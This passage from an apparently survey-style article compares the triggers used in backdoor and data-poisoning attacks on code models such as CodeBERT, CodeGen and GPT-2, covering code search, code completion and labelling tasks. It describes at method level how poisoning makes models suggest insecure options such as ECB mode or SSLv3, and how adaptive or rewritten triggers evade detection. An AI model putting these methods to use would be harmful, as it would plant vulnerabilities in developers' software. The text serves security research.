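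In the test where functions started at rank 11, the name token moved 78.75% of them into the top ten, compared with 64.90% for dead code. The name token was about twice as successful as dead code only for the top five. The vulnerable function's existing fit to the query may therefore matter as much as the choice of trigger.

The functions in both papers' worked examples also start near the top of the results. Wan and colleagues moved an unsafe function for deleting files from ninth place to first in the Transformer's results. Sun and colleagues moved a function with a known weakness that could let an attacker take down a web application from thirteenth to first in CodeBERT's. This second example is weak evidence that the attack works with rarer words. Its stated target word, "URI", is far less common than "file", but the query also contains "return", and the token in the function is one of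 the five that Sun and colleagues tested for "return".

### Two sets of figures for the same dead code

Sun and colleagues compared BADCODE with their own rerun of the earlier attack. Both groups used the same data split and starting point and fine-tuned CodeBERT for four passes, so the rerun should come close to the original results. It mostly does for "file" but differs widely for "data". The table gives the ANR for fixed dead code on CodeBERT, with the poisoning rate as a share of the examples that contain the target word.

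| Poisoning rate | "file", Wan and colleagues | "file", Sun and colleagues | "data", Wan and colleagues | "data", Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45.3% | 45.16% | 44.5% | 46.54% |
| 50% | 39.3% | 39.33% | 15.3% | 38.54% |
| 75% | 44.2% | 37.61% | 14.2% | 32.38% |
| 100% | 29.1% | 34.20% | 13.8% | 27.71% |

The two groups' results for "file" are almost identical at the lower rates, which suggests that the rerun reproduced the original attack fairly. For "data", Wan and colleagues' ANR is at most about half of Sun and colleagues' at every rate above 25%. The grammatical trigger's ANR at full poisoning is also lower in the original, at 21.0% compared with 32.21% in the rerun.

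The two groups' experiments probably differed systematically for the word "data", perhaps in the functions each group selected or the details of the inserted code. A single unlucky training run would not explain the difference in results, because Wan and colleagues obtained nearly the same value at three different rates, and Sun and colleagues' values fall steadily as the rate rises. A misprint is also unlikely, because the manuscript and conference version of each paper agree. Sun and colleagues do not comment on the difference.

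On CodeBERT, the originally published dead-code figure for "data" is 13.8%, which is better than any of BADCODE's results for that word (lower is better). The best of BADCODE's five tokens reached 16.38%, and the five average 18.16%. For "file", BADCODE does better than the original dead-code figure of 29.07%, with 10.42% for its best token and 19.10% on average. Across both words, the original dead-code figures average 21.4%, BADCODE's best tokens 13.4%, and all ten of its tokens 18.6%.

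Sun and colleagues' rerun has the advantage that comparisons within one paper are usually more reliable than comparisons between papers, because the researchers hold the training code and test lists constant. But an attack's inventors have more reason to make it perform well than a later team that needs a baseline. On CodeBERT, name tokens could lead dead code by anywhere from about 3 points (using the original figures and an average token) to 16 points (using the rerun and the best token). A third group could narrow that range by running both attacks several times with different random seeds.

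Sun and colleagues also did not test the BiRNN or the small Transformer, the models on which dead code worked best. On the BiRNN, dead code had reached an ANR of 4.43%, lower than any of BADCODE's results on CodeBERT or CodeT5. The evidence for name tokens is therefore limited to pretrained models.

### Java and a graph-based model

Sun and colleagues also tested BADCODE on the Java functions in CodeSearchNet, where its ANR was 23.21%. They call this similar to the result on Python, but it is about twice the Python average for a single token and almost equal to the average for the mix. They don't say which model, word or version of the trigger they used, so the attack may have been weaker on Java, or they may have tested the weaker version.

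The experiments include no dead-code result for Java because the earlier trigger would not compile there. It imports a library inside the function, which Python allows but Java doesn't. This limitation is specific to that trigger, since dead code doesn't need a library. Code placed under a condition that is never true works in both languages.

The other test used a search model based on a graph neural network, which processes a program as a network of connected parts instead of a sequence of tokens. BADCODE improved the ANR from 48.91% to 14.69%, close to its results on CodeBERT, even though such a model relies more on structure and might be expected to respond little to one changed name. This is probably because the graphs still contain the names. In the syntax trees that Sun and colleagues drew, the renamed variable appears at the ends of two branches, while the inserted dead code adds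 a new branch. That extra branch might make dead code either easier to learn or easier to spot in a graph-based model, but they did not test dead code on one.

### Newer models and attacks on retrieval

Research on code search has moved on to newer embedding models, but no published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared triggers by poisoning such a model's training data. The direct evidence still comes mainly from CodeBERT, CodeT5 and smaller networks. *BadCS*, the other main study of poisoning in code search, reports much lower ANRs but usually poisons a larger share of the training set.

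*Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* also used the same method of measurement when it tested a defence in 2024. It started from functions in the middle of the list, so its ANRs are no better than earlier ones at indicating what developers would see.

Natural backdoors are patterns that act like triggers in models that nobody has poisoned. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) reports two such patterns for code search. Their ANRs were 23.59% and 30.86% on CodeBERT, 24.56% and 31.56% on CodeT5, and 26.45% and 26.59% on UniXcoder, a later model of the same kind. Fixed dead code averaged 27.72% in Sun and colleagues' rerun, but it needed poisoned examples amounting to 5–12% of the training set.

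If the two studies started from similar places in the list, dead code gained hardly more from poisoning than a well-chosen pattern can gain without it. The comparison is rough because the models and test lists may differ, but it suggests a stricter test for future work, in which a poisoned trigger has to beat the best pattern that researchers can find in a clean model. Both search studies used an easier test for at least some of their triggers, measuring the trigger's own effect on a clean model. The single name token, at 11.13%, would easily pass the stricter test.

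Most recent work on search and poisoning concerns retrieval-augmented code generation, in which a search system fetches related examples and a language model uses them to write code. The attacker adds harmful documents to the collection that the system searches and leaves the training data unchanged. The search model has no backdoor, and it retrieves the harmful documents because they resemble the query.

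In *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025), an attacker who knew users' queries needed only seven vulnerable examples, about 0.075% of the collection, while an attacker without that knowledge had to add vulnerable code for every item in the collection to have a similar effect on retrieval. *ImportSnare* (2025) describes an attacker who instead guesses likely queries and adjusts documents to match them. The attack works better when the guesses are closer to real queries.

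With a backdoor, the attacker has to guess only the target word in the query, but must poison a lot of training data. Wan et al. and Sun et al. poisoned more than 20,000 training functions in their strongest tests.

A backdoor's dependence on one word may also be a weakness. A developer who asks how to "load a document" instead of "read a file" might avoid a backdoor for "file", though it might still work if the model places the two phrases close together. Neither of the two studies of triggers tested rewording. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) reworded all 85 of its target queries while keeping their meaning, and every harmful document stayed among the top three results. The attack on the code generator succeeded in 78 cases, compared with 79 for the original wording.

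## Experiments on code completion: the developer's own code as trigger

In code completion, the developer types the input, so the attacker has to rely on a context trigger and has much less freedom than in code search. Sun and colleagues could try five tokens for each target word and keep the best, but an attacker who wants to influence the choice of encryption mode has to use whatever code normally precedes that choice.

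A context trigger also has to compete with clean examples. Many clean files contain calls to an encryption library, usually followed by a sound choice, whereas hardly any contain dead code that an attacker made up. Outweighing these clean examples may not be very hard, because security choices are rare in ordinary code. Only 2% of the repositories in Schuster and colleagues' training corpus, or about 56 of 2,800, contained code that selects a mode for AES, the standard cipher. For most attacks, the researchers created 800 files with the insecure choice, so the poisoned examples may well have outnumbered the clean ones.

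### Three security choices

Schuster and colleagues trained both their models, Pythia and the one built on GPT-2, on popular Python projects from a 2020 archive of GitHub. Their reconstruction of Microsoft's Pythia listed the developer's actual choice among its top five suggestions in 88.5% of cases, slightly below the 92% that Pythia's developers had reported. The GPT-2 model reached 92.7%.

The attacks targeted three choices. The first was the encryption mode, which determines how a cipher handles a text longer than one block. The insecure option, ECB, encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks look identical after encryption and reveal patterns in the text. The second was the protocol version for a secure connection. The insecure option was the obsolete SSLv3, whose name in Python closely resembles that of a safe option, so a developer could easily accept it. The third was the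 number of times a program hashes a password to turn it into a key. A low count makes passwords faster to guess. Pythia predicts only names that belong to a module or object, not numbers, so the third attack applied only to GPT-2.

For data poisoning, they added the poisoned files for all three choices to a single training corpus and trained each model on it from scratch. For the training-controlled attack, they fine-tuned an already trained model on only the poisoned files. They then inserted lines at random places in unseen files, each line requiring one of the three choices, and counted how often the model's top suggestion was the insecure option.

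| Model and choice | Before poisoning | After data poisoning | After direct fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, encryption mode | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-2, protocol version | 2.2% | 90.5% | 93.0% |
| GPT-2, iteration count | 0.6% | 77.4% | 100.0% |
| Pythia, encryption mode | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Pythia, protocol version | 0.0% | 39.5% | 92.7% |

On GPT-2, data poisoning was almost as effective as direct fine-tuning for two of the three choices, which is strong evidence that a context trigger can work without any control over training. Poisoning was least effective for the iteration count. The insecure number ranked first in 77.4% of cases, but the model gave it an average probability of only 24.5%, compared with 100% after direct fine-tuning. A number can rank first with such a low probability because the model was choosing among all the numbers in its vocabulary.

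For the other two choices, encryption mode and protocol version, the list of options was much shorter. Schuster and colleagues simulated an editor that first lists the options the library offers and then has the model rank only those. Their top-five figures for GPT-2 are therefore a poor measure of the attack's effect, because the unpoisoned model already had ECB in its top five every time and the insecure protocol version in 91% of cases.

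The attack on Pythia's choice of encryption mode never made ECB the top suggestion, which is the most important measure of success. Data poisoning did make ECB appear in the top five more often, up from 72.8% to 91.8%. Schuster and colleagues note that Pythia is less susceptible here but don't explain why. The trigger may be part of the reason. In the protocol attack, they assumed that the module always has the same name, which comes directly before the choice of protocol. Several encryption modules offer a choice of mode, so the code before it varies more. That may be harder for a small recurrent network like Pythia to learn, although GPT-2 had no such difficulty.

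Data poisoning did not change the overall accuracy of either model, but it made suggestions close to the trigger less accurate. When the researchers tested other uses of the same two libraries, the share of correct top suggestions fell from 41% to 29% for the connection library and from 60% to 50% for the AES library. The poisoning therefore affected more than the specific choice it targeted. A developer who works with these libraries every day might notice worse suggestions but would probably not suspect an attack.

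### Narrowing the trigger to one project

Schuster and colleagues also tried to make the backdoor affect only one victim. They looked for a *targeting feature*, text that appears near the top of many of the victim's files and almost nowhere else, such as the name of the project's main module or a standard header comment. It has to be near the top because these models process only the code before the cursor.

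Some poisoned files contained the feature above the security choice, followed by the insecure option, while others lacked the feature and used a secure option. A model that learns from both kinds should suggest the insecure option only when the feature and the security choice appear together. The table shows how often the insecure option was the top suggestion in the victim's files and in other people's.

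| Model and choice | Data poisoning, victim | Data poisoning, others | Direct fine-tuning, victim | Direct fine-tuning, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, encryption mode | 49.5% | 22.0% | 73.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-2, protocol version | 46.3% | 25.0% | 69.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-2, iteration count | 37.7% | 25.4% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| Pythia, encryption mode | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.3% | 0.8% |
| Pythia, protocol version | 96.7% | 11.7% | 58.2% | 3.3% |

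The paper's introduction highlights the results of direct fine-tuning, which separated the victim from everyone else almost perfectly on GPT-2. With data poisoning, the insecure option still came first in 22–25% of other people's files, and the victim's rate was only about 1.5 to 2.3 times as high. For the iteration count, the average probability of the insecure number was 39.8% in the victim's files and 36.8% elsewhere, so the feature made hardly any difference. The separation was this weak even after the researchers increased the number of poisoned files of each kind from 800 to 3,000 and repeated the feature within the files.

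Differences in training probably explain much of this gap. An attacker who fine-tunes the model can train it only on the security choice, so every update teaches it to distinguish the victim from others. In ordinary training, the model has to predict every token in every file, and this distinction is a tiny part of that task. The results for targeted data poisoning are also less certain than the rest because they come from only three projects per security choice. This small sample may be why Pythia shows the opposite pattern for the protocol version, with data poisoning working better than direct fine-tuning.

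In three case studies, Schuster and colleagues used code that already existed in real projects instead of inserting test lines. After targeted fine-tuning, GPT-2 gave the insecure option a probability of 98–100% in the victim's project, while the average probability in other projects fell to less than 1%. The average is weak evidence because they had only four files from other projects for each type of choice.

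The developer's earlier choices also affect what a backdoored model suggests. In one of these projects, the encryption module selects a mode twice, once to encrypt and once to decrypt, and the model's second suggestion depends heavily on the developer's first choice. A developer who accepts the insecure mode the first time will probably see it suggested again in the same file, while one who rejects it may not.

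Not every project has a good targeting feature. Among more than 200 repositories, three features covered over half of the files in about 50% of projects when the researchers excluded comments, and in about 60% when comments were allowed. The attack experiments used only projects whose features worked well. The researchers also extracted the features from the same files on which they tested the attack, whereas a real attacker would have to rely on the victim reusing those features in new code.

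### Learning a relation instead of a fixed pairing

Schuster and colleagues' insecure examples contain the whole payload, and the model learns to repeat it after the trigger. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TROJANPUZZLE*, asked whether a model could instead learn a relation between the trigger and the output. In each of their poisoned examples, one word in the context reappears in the output. The word changes from example to example, so the model has to learn to copy it from the context rather than memorize it. If a developer's file contains the right word in the right place, the model can copy it and produce a payload that did not appear in full in any poisoned example.

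The researchers compared TrojanPuzzle with two attacks that use a fixed pairing. The first, which they call Simple, is Schuster and colleagues' method, in which the insecure example is ordinary code. The second, Covert, puts the same example into documentation text. They fine-tuned two versions of CodeGen, an open family of code models from Salesforce, with 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The fine-tuning set had 80,000 Python files, of which 160, or 0.2%, were poisoned.

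The payloads represented four well-known weaknesses: cross-site scripting, path traversal, unsafe loading of data and SQL injection. For each one, the researchers took 40 unseen files, cut them off just before the security choice and had the model complete them. They counted the attack as successful on a file if at least one of the first *k* suggestions contained the intended payload. The figures below are averages over the four weaknesses and three passes of fine-tuning.

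| Attack | 350M model, ten suggestions | 350M model, fifty suggestions | 2.7B model, ten suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 41.9% | 56.9% | 35.4% |
| Covert | 41.3% | 54.6% | 34.6% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.4% | 38.5% | 18.5% |

It made almost no difference whether the example was code or documentation text. The model evidently applied what it learned from text in comments to real code, so the trigger doesn't have to appear in training in the form developers later type. TrojanPuzzle succeeded about half as often with ten suggestions. The unpoisoned small model averaged about 4% by the same measure, so most of TrojanPuzzle's success was due to the poisoning.

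The rates are low compared with Schuster and colleagues' 77–100% on GPT-2, but GPT-2 only had to choose one item from a list, while CodeGen had to write a payload of several tokens. However, Aghakhani and colleagues used a generous measure. In the middle column, they counted a model as a full success if it wrote the payload in just one of fifty suggestions, and they reported the best of three settings for how much the suggestions vary. A developer who sees only one suggestion would see the payload less often.

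It is harder to judge how far the model learned a relation. It may have learned the payloads in earlier training, since all of them are real ways of writing code. Without any poisoning, the small model wrote the insecure path traversal code within ten suggestions for 12.5% of the files. The poisoned examples might therefore have only prompted the model to reproduce a pattern it had already learned. The best evidence against this is the unsafe data loading payload, which the unpoisoned model never produced, even though the attacks were among their most successful there. An experiment in which the word in the context differed from the word in the output would show whether the model was copying from the context or reproducing code from earlier training.

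The attacks seemed to work better when the payload was more common in existing code. All three had the most difficulty with cross-site scripting, whose payload appeared only seven times in the 18,310 repositories the researchers had collected. They were most successful with path traversal, whose payload appeared 504 times, and unsafe loading, whose payload appeared 87 times. Aghakhani and colleagues suggest that a rare payload requires a larger change to the model. This explanation is plausible but untested, and there are only four weaknesses to compare. If it is correct, the success of an attack on code completion depends on the payload as well as the trigger.

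A relation also depends more on the developer's code than a fixed pairing does, because the file has to contain the word that the model should copy. The word was present in 98% of the relevant files for cross-site scripting, 92% for unsafe loading and 88% for path traversal, but only 37% for SQL injection, where most developers would not have supplied the whole trigger.

The larger model was slightly more resistant to all three attacks on average. After one pass of fine-tuning, however, TrojanPuzzle succeeded on 26.9% of files with the larger model and 18.1% with the smaller one. More capable models may learn the relation TrojanPuzzle relies on sooner, though two models are too few to establish a trend. Further training weakened the attacks. In the path traversal test on the small model, TrojanPuzzle's success rate with ten suggestions fell from 52.5% after two passes to 17.5% after ten passes.

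Aghakhani and colleagues also tried targeting one developer, as Schuster and colleagues had. For path traversal, they added a line naming the author to both the poisoned files and the test files. After one pass, the three attacks succeeded on an average of about 81% of files with fifty suggestions. After three passes, Simple and Covert still succeeded on 75% and 70%, but TrojanPuzzle had fallen to 45%. Every test file contained the author's line, so the results show that the backdoor still worked on the targeted developer but not whether it also affected others. Schuster and colleagues' data poisoning of GPT-2 had affected other developers too.

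### Comments, code structure and style as triggers

CodeBreaker (2024) focused on the payload rather than the trigger. It used a language model to rewrite the payload so that it worked as before but was harder to recognize, as Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beware What You Autocomplete*. Gao and colleagues reran CodeBreaker, Simple, Covert, TrojanPuzzle and two other attacks on CodeGen and found that the attacks could still manipulate the model. Most used only 20 poisoned files alongside 80,000 clean ones. The default trigger was text rather than a programming context, which makes the attack easier to study but less realistic, unless developers would write the same text on their own.

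A preprint posted in July 2026, which has not been peer-reviewed, directly compares text with code structure as a trigger. The experiments used a CodeGen model with 350 million parameters, fine-tuned on 17,715 Python functions from CodeSearchNet with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, which people often share online. In the preprint's scenario, the attacker trains and publishes the adapter, so this is a training-controlled attack, although the experiments altered only the training data.

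Three of the triggers were comments that resemble developers' notes. The other five were structural changes to the code: a renamed variable, a renamed function, a number written as a sum, and two forms of dead code. When 5% of the training set was poisoned, the model wrote the payload for 90.7% of prompts with a comment trigger but only 31.0% of those with a structural trigger. It also wrote the payload for some prompts without a trigger, 2.0% in the comment case and 17.5% in the structural case. The triggers therefore raised the rate by about 89 points for comments and less than 14 for structural changes.

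The comparison was slightly uneven, because the five structural triggers shared the same number of poisoned examples as the three comments, leaving fewer for each. But this cannot explain the difference. Even with a separate model trained for each structural trigger, the average success rate was only 52.1% at the same poisoning rate. Reaching 83% required a poisoning rate of 20%, or roughly 3,500 examples for one trigger, while the comments reached that level with about 60 examples each.

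The preprint also claims that models learn structural triggers only as a general sign of unusual code. Four of the five models trained on a single structural trigger wrote the payload in 35–55% of cases when given a different one. If this result holds, it is important because such a backdoor would respond to many ordinary programs. However, the preprint compares these rates with a baseline of 0.5–2%, while its model trained on all five structural triggers wrote the payload for 17.5% of clean prompts. Some of the models' responses to unfamiliar triggers might therefore have occurred without any trigger.

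The fifth model, trained on renamed functions, hardly responded to the other triggers, and the authors take this as a sign that it had learned its own trigger precisely. But in the same test it responded to its own trigger only 5% of the time, compared with 55.5% in an earlier test. The preprint does not explain the discrepancy, and without an explanation this model is not good evidence of precise learning.

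Comments worked as triggers partly because of their meaning. Models trained on one trigger comment responded to a reworded version in 14.5–22% of cases, far more often than to clean prompts, so a developer might activate such a backdoor without typing the exact words. But the high success rates for comments may not apply to triggers that developers write often. A search of the training set found no exact match for any of the triggers, so the model had no clean examples that contradicted the poisoned ones. In Schuster and colleagues' attack, the poisoned examples had to outweigh clean ones that contained the same context triggers.

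*Poison with Style*, also from 2026, tests a trigger that developers might supply by habit.

*Poison with Style* (2026) uses code formatting as the trigger and attacks Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model than CodeGen. In a test with real-world code, after poisoning meant to make the model omit input checks, it wrote vulnerable code for 90.9% of prompts with the trigger and 5.8% of those without it. The original model's rate on the prompts without the trigger was 3.4%, so the backdoor had little effect on them. The attack was weaker for SQL injection, where the share of vulnerable code in another test rose from 10.4% to 67.2%. A formatting style occurs throughout a file and doesn't depend on any particular library, so it could reach developers whom a context trigger would miss. It would also single out people who share a style, much as a targeting feature singles out a project, but the attacker would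 have less control over who they are.

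## Experiments on other code tasks: from fixed to adaptive triggers

Many experiments on triggers use models that take a whole program and label, name, describe or repair it. In these tasks, as in code search, the attacker can supply the program that contains the trigger, so almost any edit can serve as the trigger. The attacker also usually wants the same output every time, which is easier for a model to learn than ranking one function above hundreds of others. Most attacks therefore succeed on more than 90% of inputs when there is no defence. The choice of trigger matters mainly when the attacker can poison very little data or doesn't know what data the victim will use.

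### Fixed and varied dead code

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi tested fixed and grammatical triggers on method-name prediction, in which a model reads the body of a function and predicts its name. They trained a recurrent network on about 490,000 Java functions and another on about 408,000 Python functions from CodeSearchNet. They also trained code2seq, a model that reads paths through a program's syntax tree, on the Java functions. None of these models was pretrained.

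With the static target, the model had to give the same name to every function that contained the trigger. With the dynamic target, it had to put "new" in front of the name it would otherwise have given. The researchers added poisoned copies of ordinary examples until the copies made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training set.

| Model and language | Target | Poisoning rate | ASR, fixed trigger | ASR, grammatical trigger |
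|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, Java | static | 1% | 99.9% | 97.2% |
| Recurrent network, Python | static | 1% | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| code2seq, Java | static | 1% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Recurrent network, Java | dynamic | 10% | 69.8% | 67.9% |
| Recurrent network, Python | dynamic | 10% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| code2seq, Java | dynamic | 10% | 65.8% | 59.0% |

The grammatical trigger worked almost as well as the fixed one, which surprised Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi. Wan and colleagues later found the same with small code search networks. Their random insertions also shared a common form.

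The type of target made a much larger difference. In Java, increasing the poisoning rate from 5% to 10% raised the success rate for the dynamic target from under 30% to between 59% and 70%. In Python, the same increase left the success rate near 18%. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi suggest that the Python task was harder, since even the clean model predicted names less accurately in that language.

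The way success was measured may also be part of the reason. An attack with a dynamic target counted as successful only if the model added "new" and the rest of the name matched its prediction for the unaltered function. A weak model's predictions may change after any small edit, so the Python model could have learned the trigger better than 18% suggests.

Most later experiments, including those of Lee and colleagues in October 2026, use static targets, so their high success rates apply to the easier kind of backdoor.

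### Four families of edits

Li and colleagues widened the choice of triggers in 2022 with their CodePoisoner attack. It can rename a function or variable, replace a number with an equivalent expression, insert dead code, or insert a snippet written by a language model. The first three leave the program's behaviour unchanged, but the snippet may change it.

The snippet generated by a language model differs most from earlier triggers. The language model continues the program from a randomly chosen point, so each poisoned example receives different code. The examples share no line or template, only the language model's style. Li and colleagues argue that the victim model learns to recognize this style. It might instead learn to recognize statements unrelated to the rest of the function, which would also produce a working backdoor.

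They tested the attack on defect detection, clone detection and code repair. For each task, they attacked CodeBERT and one model trained from scratch. With 2% of the training set poisoned, the average success rate was 98.3%. If the four families count equally in this average, each must have averaged at least about 93%, so they cannot have differed much.

The 98.3% rate is also more convincing than it would be under the usual measure, because Li and colleagues counted only inputs that the poisoned model had not given the target label before they added the trigger. The edit itself might still change some labels, but this could hardly explain such a high rate.

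### Names computed for each program

Yang and colleagues tested AFRAIDOOR, their attack with adaptive variable names, on method-name prediction and on summarization, in which a model describes a function in a sentence. They poisoned 5% of a set of 300,000 Python functions from CodeSearchNet. The victim models were CodeBERT, CodeT5 and PLBART, all pretrained on code. The team crafted the triggers with a much simpler two-layer recurrent network, because they assumed the attacker would not know which model the victim would train.

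AFRAIDOOR made the victim models produce the exact target sentence in 93.8–98.5% of cases and the exact target name in 97.0–98.2%. Names chosen with a small recurrent network therefore worked on three larger models of a different kind. Fixed and grammatical dead code reached 100% on all three models and both tasks, so the adaptive trigger's success rate was 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points lower. Yang and colleagues accept the lower rate because they wanted a trigger that is harder to detect.

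In their survey, Hussain and colleagues describe triggers that vary between examples as stealthier and more powerful than fixed ones. These results don't support the claim about power if "powerful" means a higher success rate before any defence.

The results also differ from those for code search, where CodeBERT resisted dead code much better than small networks did. With 5% of the data poisoned, the fixed trigger reached 99.4% on Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's recurrent network for Python and 100% on Yang and colleagues' pretrained models. Pretraining gave no protection here, probably because in this task a model can learn to give one fixed answer without learning to compare functions.

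### Closeness to the target and consistency

A trigger that already makes the target output more likely should be easier to learn, because training only has to strengthen an association that the model learned from ordinary code. For each poisoned example, training reduces the loss −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the target output. Suppose a clean model gives the target a probability of one in a million when the function contains an arbitrary trigger, and one in a thousand when it contains names related to the target. The loss starts at 13.8 with the arbitrary trigger and at 6.9 with the related names, so training has half as much loss to remove.

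The name tokens that worked best in Sun and colleagues' attack on code search were already associated with the target word, which supports this argument. Yang and colleagues also chose names that push the model towards the target, but they used the closeness between names and target to explain why their trigger is hard to detect, not why a model would learn it easily.

Consistency also matters, and adaptive triggers are less consistent than fixed ones. A fixed trigger puts the same tokens in every poisoned example, so each example strengthens the same association. An adaptive trigger uses different names each time, so the model has to learn what they have in common. An example also changes the model very little during training if the model already nearly produces the target output for it. AFRAIDOOR's slightly lower success suggests that, at a poisoning rate of 5%, consistency helped the attack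 more than closeness to the target output. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because AFRAIDOOR changes names while the other two triggers add statements.

### Rewriting code in a rare style

*Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a trigger that adds nothing to the program. The attacker replaces a common code pattern with a rare equivalent, such as an unusual form of loop or an unusual way of increasing a counter. The paper lists 25 such patterns for C, C++ and Java. The attack converts every instance of the common pattern in a poisoned function.

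Ye and colleagues choose patterns by two measures. The first is how often a pattern occurs in ordinary code, which they estimate from The Stack, a very large public collection of source code. They look for patterns that occur in fewer than 10% of programs. The second measure is how quickly a model learns the trigger. If L₁ is the average loss on the poisoned examples after the first pass over the training data, and Lₖ is the average loss after pass k, then

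trigger sensitivity = (L₁ − Lₖ)/L₁

where k is usually 2 or 3. A value of 0.9 means that the loss fell by 90% between those two passes.

Experiments on CodeBERT support both measures to some extent. Ye and colleagues found that the attack's success rate fell as more clean training examples contained the trigger pattern, averaging less than half when 60% of them did. Clean examples that contain the trigger also affect context triggers in code completion.

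Sensitivity also correlated strongly with success rate across 15 triggers, at 0.84 for clone detection and 0.79 for defect detection. This is weaker evidence that sensitivity predicts success, because the models trained for only three passes and the sensitivity score covers most or all of the training that produced the success rate. There was also one large exception, a pattern with a sensitivity of 0.72 that never succeeded in clone detection.

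The rarity rule has an exception as well. Ye and colleagues cite one pattern, which occurs in 88% of C programs, as an example of a style too common to work, but it reached 100% in clone detection with only 1% of the training set poisoned. The pattern may be rarer in Java, the language of the clone detection dataset. Another possible explanation is that the 88% counts every program with at least one instance, and functions that use the pattern throughout may be much rarer.

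The best trigger also depended on the task. At the same 1% rate, an unusual naming style succeeded in 97.3% of cases in defect detection but 2.1% in clone detection. An unusual way of incrementing a counter succeeded in 29.4% of cases in defect detection and 99.5% in clone detection. A ranking of triggers from one task may therefore be of little use for another.

In their main comparison, Ye and colleagues attacked CodeBERT with four kinds of trigger on four tasks, including translation from Java to C#. The first four columns of figures show the success rates when 1% of the training set was poisoned.

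| Trigger | Clone detection | Defect detection | Translation | Repair | Average at 1% | Average at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | 100.0% | 99.8% | 90.6% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Adaptive names (AFRAIDOOR) | 99.7% | 88.4% | 97.1% | 88.2% | 93.3% | 96.9% |
| Fixed name token | 99.7% | 99.7% | 70.7% | 98.2% | 92.1% | 97.9% |
| Equivalent rewrites | 93.7% | 70.5% | 78.3% | 97.7% | 85.0% | 97.0% |

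With so little poisoned data, dead code was the strongest trigger on average and rewrites were the weakest. When 5% of the data was poisoned, all four averages were within three points of each other. The inserted dead code hardly ever appears in ordinary code, but every rewrite sometimes does, so a model probably needs more poisoned examples to learn a rewrite as a trigger.

Rewrites did best in JavaScript. When Ye and colleagues poisoned 10% of a JavaScript summarization dataset, two rewrites reached attack success rates of about 90%, compared with 88% for dead code, 77% for the name token and 74% for AFRAIDOOR. In Java, Go and PHP, dead code did better. Rewrites also worked on StarCoder, the largest victim model in this line of experiments, with three billion parameters, where they reached 93% to 98% at the same poisoning rate.

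An attacker can also combine two rewrites. In defect detection with 1% of the training data poisoned, unusual ways of changing a counter had an average attack success rate of 8.7%, and an unusual loop had a rate of 31.7%. Using both in the same function raised the average to 66.4%. With 10% poisoned, each approach reached about 90%, so combining them helped only when poisoned examples were scarce.

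These smaller results are very noisy. One rewritten loop has four success rates in the paper, ranging from 58.6% to 86.3%, for the same model, dataset and 1% poisoning rate. Many of the percentages are consistent with test sets of only 80 to 120 functions, perhaps because researchers can rewrite a loop only in functions that have one. In clone detection, the name token's success rate is 3.9% in one table and 99.7% in another, both at a 1% poisoning rate. Differences of 10 or 20 points between individual triggers in this study are therefore weak evidence that one trigger works better than another.

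### Triggers built on other data

Yang and colleagues built AFRAIDOOR's triggers using data from the same source as the victim models' training data. A real attacker usually won't know which dataset the victim will use. In *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, Chang, Huang and colleagues tested what happens when the sources differ and proposed an attack called STAB for that case.

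Like AFRAIDOOR, STAB renames variables with the help of another model, but it trains that model differently. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ with a low loss L(θ). At some of these solutions, which researchers call sharp, a small change in the parameters raises the loss a lot. STAB instead minimizes the worst loss within a small distance ρ of the parameters:

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ)

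This favours flat solutions, where small changes matter less, so names chosen with such a model should depend less on peculiarities of its training data. STAB also chooses all the new names in a function together, whereas AFRAIDOOR chooses them one at a time.

The researchers used three collections of Python code: Py150, CodeSearchNet and PyTorrent. They built triggers on each collection and used them to attack models trained on each, which gave nine combinations. They attacked PLBART and CodeT5 on the same two tasks that Yang and colleagues used, with a poisoning rate of 5%. The table gives success rates averaged over both models and both tasks.

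| Victim's data | AFRAIDOOR, built on the same data | AFRAIDOOR, built on other data | STAB, built on the same data | STAB, built on other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Py150 | 78.7% | 66.2% | 79.2% | 78.0% |
| CodeSearchNet | 95.4% | 90.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| PyTorrent | 81.3% | 76.0% | 82.4% | 81.4% |
| Average | 85.2% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 85.0% |

When the attacker had the right data, the two attacks performed almost equally. With other data, AFRAIDOOR lost nearly eight points and STAB lost about one. This is good evidence that adaptive triggers can carry over to other datasets, and that how the attacker builds them matters. The average advantage of 7.5 points is smaller than the 12.4% in the paper's abstract, which is closer to the gap on Py150 alone.

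The training method accounted for part of the gain. STAB's success on PLBART fell by an average of 3.6 points with ordinary training, and by 2.2 points when the researchers chose names one at a time instead of together. Setting ρ too high also weakened the attack. The researchers suggest that the triggers then became too varied for the victim model to learn a consistent pattern.

The victim's dataset affected success more than the choice between the two attacks. Even with triggers built on the same data, both attacks had success rates about 17 percentage points higher on CodeSearchNet than on Py150. The number of poisoned examples can't fully explain this gap, because PyTorrent had the most (about 10,000, compared with 7,500 for CodeSearchNet) but its success rates were much closer to those for Py150. Yang and colleagues tested AFRAIDOOR only on CodeSearchNet, the most favourable of the three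 datasets for the attacks.

All three collections contain public Python code, so they differ only modestly, and a company's private code might differ more. The paper also gives no success rates for fixed dead code before a defence is applied. A fixed trigger doesn't depend on a crafting model, so it should work equally well whichever data the attacker has.

### Comparing the families

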